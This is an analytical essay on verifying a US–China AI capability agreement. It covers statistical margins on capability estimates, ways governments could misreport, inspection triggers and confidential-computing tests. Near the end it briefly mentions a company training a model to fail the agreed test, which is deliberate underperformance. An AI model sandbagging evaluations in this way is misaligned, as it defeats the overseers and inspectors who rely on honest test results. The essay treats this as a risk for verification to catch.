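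The parties would agree in advance on an allowance for how far apart two honest figures may be. Suppose a government declares that its best model completes 58 percent of a set of intrusion tasks, and its rival estimates 45 percent. If each figure has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5.7, and 95 percent of honest differences will be within about 11 points. A gap of 13 would need an explanation. If the rival can't run the model and its estimate has a standard deviation of 8, the allowance grows to 17.5 points and the 13-point gap is within it. That would show only that the rival's evidence is too weak to contradict the declaration, not that the declaration is right. A government that wants to keep its estimate secret could record only whether the declaration was within the allowance.

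The baseline should expire when expected progress exceeds its error margin. If the best models gain 2 points a month on the agreed test and the margin is 8 points, the baseline lasts about four months. Better elicitation could make it obsolete sooner, so Scher and colleagues want their technical body to track elicitation methods. Under their proposal, in an emergency the head of that body could change thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council would have to approve the change.

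### Averaging 8 months and 4

Governments that exchanged their estimates openly could combine them into one number. For example, an American agency might estimate the capability lag at 8 months and a Chinese agency might estimate it at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. These figures are invented, since neither government has published an estimate with a margin of error.

The average is 6 months. If the only errors are random and independent, the standard deviation of the average is 1.5 divided by the square root of 2, or 1.06 months. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 2.1 months, so the lag would be between 3.9 and 8.1 months. The average seems more precise than either estimate alone, since each has a margin of 2.9 months.

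A negotiator should be suspicious of this result, because the calculation does not account for the 4-month disagreement between the two agencies. Two honest agencies with only random errors would disagree that much about 6 percent of the time. More likely, they are measuring somewhat different things, perhaps because one gives more weight to hacking and the other to mathematics.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials of a drug, and often use a method that the statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986. The method first calculates the variance of the estimates, a measure of how spread out they are. Each of the two estimates is 2 months from the average, so the variance is (2² + 2²) / (2 − 1) = 8. Random error accounts for 1.5², or 2.25, of this. The method treats the other 5.75 as real disagreement between the estimators and adds it to the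 variance of each estimate. The average then has a variance of 8 / 2 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives a margin of 3.9 months. The lag is now between 2.1 and 9.9 months.

Even this margin is probably too narrow, because one gap between two agencies is very little evidence of how much agencies disagree in general. The usual statistical correction for such a small sample would widen the margin to about 25 months, which is too wide to use in a negotiation. To get a reasonable margin, the parties would need several more estimators whose methods really differed.

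Neither calculation can detect an error that both agencies share. Suppose both test only released models, and American companies hold their best models back for 3 months longer than Chinese companies do. Both agencies will then underestimate the true lag by 3 months, and so will their average. If each estimated 6 months, the DerSimonian–Laird method would find no disagreement and return the narrow margin of 2.1 months, leaving the true lag of 9 months outside the range. Adding agencies that make the same error would make the result more misleading, because the margin would shrink while the average stayed 3 months too low. With ten agencies, the margin would be only 0.9 months.

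The parties could instead record the two figures side by side, as 8 ± 2.9 and 4 ± 2.9. This keeps the disagreement visible, and each government can sign without giving up its own estimate. Whether they need a single number depends on the rule. If a duty applies whenever the lag is less than 12 months, it applies under either estimate, and the parties don't need to settle the dispute. They do need to settle it if the threshold is 6 months, because the duty would then apply under only one of the estimates. Negotiators could sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a threshold that doesn't fall between the two estimates.

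Two figures can also measure change better than one average. If the American estimate is always 2 months too high, a fall from 8 months to 5 is still a true fall of 3 months, because the same bias affects both readings. This advantage disappears if either agency changes its tests without remeasuring the old models. A side-by-side baseline should therefore require each party to keep its method, or to repeat the starting measurement whenever it changes that method.

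### Who gains from a false figure

An average is also easy to manipulate. Suppose each government only wants the baseline to match its own honest estimate. The Americans believe the lag is 8 months and expect the Chinese to report 4. If the Americans report 12, the average is 8. But if the Chinese expect a report of 12, they can bring the average back to 4 by reporting minus 4, claiming to be four months ahead. The Americans would then have to report 20 to get the average back to 8, and each side would have reason to keep exaggerating more.

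A limit on what each side may report would stop the escalation, but the limit would then determine the baseline, even when the evidence is the same. If reports have to be between 0 and 12 months, the Americans will report 12 and the Chinese 0, for an average of 6 months. If the upper limit is 24, the Americans will report 16 and the Chinese 0, for an average of 8.

Governments could also manipulate the error margins. Statisticians often give more weight to estimates with smaller standard deviations. If the American agency claimed a standard deviation of 0.5 months instead of 1.5, its estimate would count nine times as much as the Chinese one, and the weighted average would move from 6 to 7.6 months. A government that prefers weak enforcement could instead widen the baseline's margin. If the American agency reported 12 months instead of 8, the DerSimonian–Laird margin would double to 7.8 months,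 and its government could argue that the baseline was too uncertain to act on.

Which way a government wants to push depends on the rule:

| Rule | Tempting error |
|---|---|
| Report every model above a fixed score | Understate one's own models |
| Improve by no more than a tenth on today's level | Overstate one's own models |
| Both sides come down to a common ceiling | Understate one's own models and overstate the rival's |
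| The trailing country gets extra time | The trailing country understates its models, and the leader overstates them |

An agreement that combined several of these rules would give a government conflicting reasons to lie, which might make its declarations more honest. Developers' advertising could also expose false declarations, but only for models that someone is trying to sell. A government that declared a score of 50 for a model would have trouble explaining why the developer was advertising 62.

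With a third estimator, the parties could use the median, the middle value, instead of the average. If the reports are 8, 4 and 5.5 months, the median is 5.5, and it stays 5.5 even if the Americans change their report to 80. Neither government can pull the result towards its own figure by exaggerating. But the third party in effect decides the baseline, so both sides have to trust it. China does not belong to the network of testing institutes, and the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, so there is no obvious candidate.

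A more practical safeguard is to check each government's calibration. If both governments had to submit sealed estimates for new open-weight models before testing them together, each would build a record of accuracy. A government that usually overestimated in its own favour would find it harder to insist on its figure for closed models. However, a government could still report honestly on open models and lie about closed ones.

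### Notify, consult, inspect

Once the parties have a baseline and a margin, they have to decide what response a worrying measurement requires. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifying side first asks for clarification, then investigates a particular site or activity more closely, and then asks for more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases, it could demand that some chips be switched off during the investigation, or impose a partial penalty.

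Scher and colleagues attach deadlines to similar steps. A government that receives a complaint has to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the governing council then orders a challenge inspection, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and it can order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own site.

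Even these deadlines are too slow for some violations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100 chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in a little over a day, and 100,000 chips could in under three hours. The run could be over before anyone acknowledged the complaint, which is a good reason for the draft's requirement that inspectors approve large runs in advance.

Neither ladder specifies how large a discrepancy should set off each step. The error margin can supply those numbers. Take a limit of 60 percent on the agreed intrusion tasks and three duties:

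- *Notify* when the measured score is high enough that the model could plausibly be over the limit. This trigger is 1.645 standard deviations below 60, so that a model exactly at the limit would escape notification only 5 percent of the time.
- *Consult* when the measured score reaches 60.
- *Inspect* when the score is 1.645 standard deviations above 60. A model exactly at the limit would set off an inspection 5 percent of the time.

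The table shows how the triggers move as the measurement gets worse. The last two columns are for a model that complies easily (true score 50) and one that breaks the limit (true score 68).

| Standard deviation | Notify | Consult | Inspect | Model at 50 requires notification | Model at 68 sets off an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 56.7 | 60 | 63.3 | less than 0.1% | 99% |
| 4 points | 53.4 | 60 | 66.6 | 20% | 64% |
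| 8 points | 46.8 | 60 | 73.2 | 65% | 26% |

A wider margin makes the mildest duty apply at lower scores and the harshest only at higher ones. With a standard deviation of 8 points, most models that score 50 would require a notice, and only about a quarter of those that score 68 would trigger an inspection. The extra notices do little harm if both sides treat them as routine, but the missed inspections are more serious.

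Under these triggers, a government can protect itself by obstructing testing, because obstruction widens the margin and raises the inspection trigger. The agreement could prevent this by fixing the inspection trigger at the value for a good measurement, here 66.6, whenever the tested side is responsible for the poor data. Scher and colleagues have a comparable rule for compute, under which inspectors can refuse a training run if the developer does not give them enough access to its data. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

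Another loophole is to stay just under several limits at once. Baker and colleagues describe a country that trains partly on unreported time in its declared data centres and partly in hidden ones, keeping each part under its own limit. They suggest setting each of these limits at half the overall limit, so that the two parts together can't exceed it. A capability agreement might need a similar buffer if two models, each below the limit, could complete the forbidden tasks together.

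Numerical triggers could also bypass the veto in Scher and colleagues' draft. If the parties agree in advance that a score above 66.6 leads to an inspection, the council does not need to vote on it. The accused government could still refuse entry, but it would be publicly breaking a specific promise rather than casting a lawful veto.

Only the lowest rung resembles anything Washington and Beijing have agreed to, namely the incident channel of September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said the original US proposal required the two countries to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. He thought it would need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. The contacts matter because earlier hotlines have a poor record. In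 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### What a test gives away

All these steps require governments to reveal something. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this requirement is the main reason arms control is so rare. A country must be open enough to prove that it is complying, but that openness may expose weaknesses or secrets that its rival can use. If no level of openness both proves compliance and protects the country's security, the two countries will keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

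AI makes the trade-off unusually severe because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, whereas an inspector can count missiles without acquiring one. But some parts of a declaration are less sensitive than others. Baker and colleagues consider the location of data centres less sensitive than the models and code inside them. A rival could use a list of sites to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

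One reply to Coe and Vaynman is managed access, in which the host decides what inspectors see as long as they can still answer the agreed question. Under New START, for example, Russian and American hosts covered the warheads but let inspectors count them. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read training data only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and would not let them remove data or storage devices. They would also allow less invasive checks at military and intelligence sites. Managed access works less well for capability tests, because an inspector who watches a model break into a network may learn how the model did it.

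Governments could also have a third party run the tests. In Scher and colleagues' draft, officials of the technical body run the evaluations in monitored facilities. Other governments may receive a summary but don't get access to models they did not train. Another article, however, requires the technical body to give all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from disclosure. The body can also ask for copies of a model during and after training. The draft does not explain how the duty to share everything fits with the promise to restrict access to models.

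The most ambitious way to protect both sides' secrets is confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that lets two parties supply encrypted data that only an agreed program can read. One government supplies its model and the other supplies its test. The chip runs the test, reports the result and signs it to prove that the agreed program produced it. The tester never sees the model, and the model's owner never sees the questions and so can't train the model to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of evaluation in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

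The parties can limit leaks by limiting the size of the answer. A score on 150 tasks has 151 possible values, so it fits into 8 bits. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so even thousands of test scores would contain far too little data to leak the model. The hardware is the weak point. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions of confidential computing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that existing chips probably could not withstand a well-resourced state. Both studies suggest small computing centres that the two sides guard together. These centres could take in information freely but release only short answers.

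People can supply evidence without exposing a model. An employee might know that a company has an unreleased system, or that it trained a model to fail the agreed test, even if no test result shows this. Baker and colleagues think programmes to protect such whistleblowers could start with little preparation, although their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal those people were. Scher and colleagues would add anonymous reporting channels and offers of asylum. They also considered payments, but noted that governments might see these as paying citizens to betray their country.

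None of these methods keeps the score itself secret. If a government proves that its best model completes 58 percent of intrusion tasks, its rival learns roughly how well that model can attack computers, however securely the test was run. The parties could reveal less by reporting only which duty applies. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the chip would report only whether the score was below 53.4, between 53.4 and 60, between 60 and 66.6, or above 66.6. This would make the baseline less precise. For example, a rival would not learn that the model had improved from 54 to 59, though it might consider that improvement the best reason to start talks.
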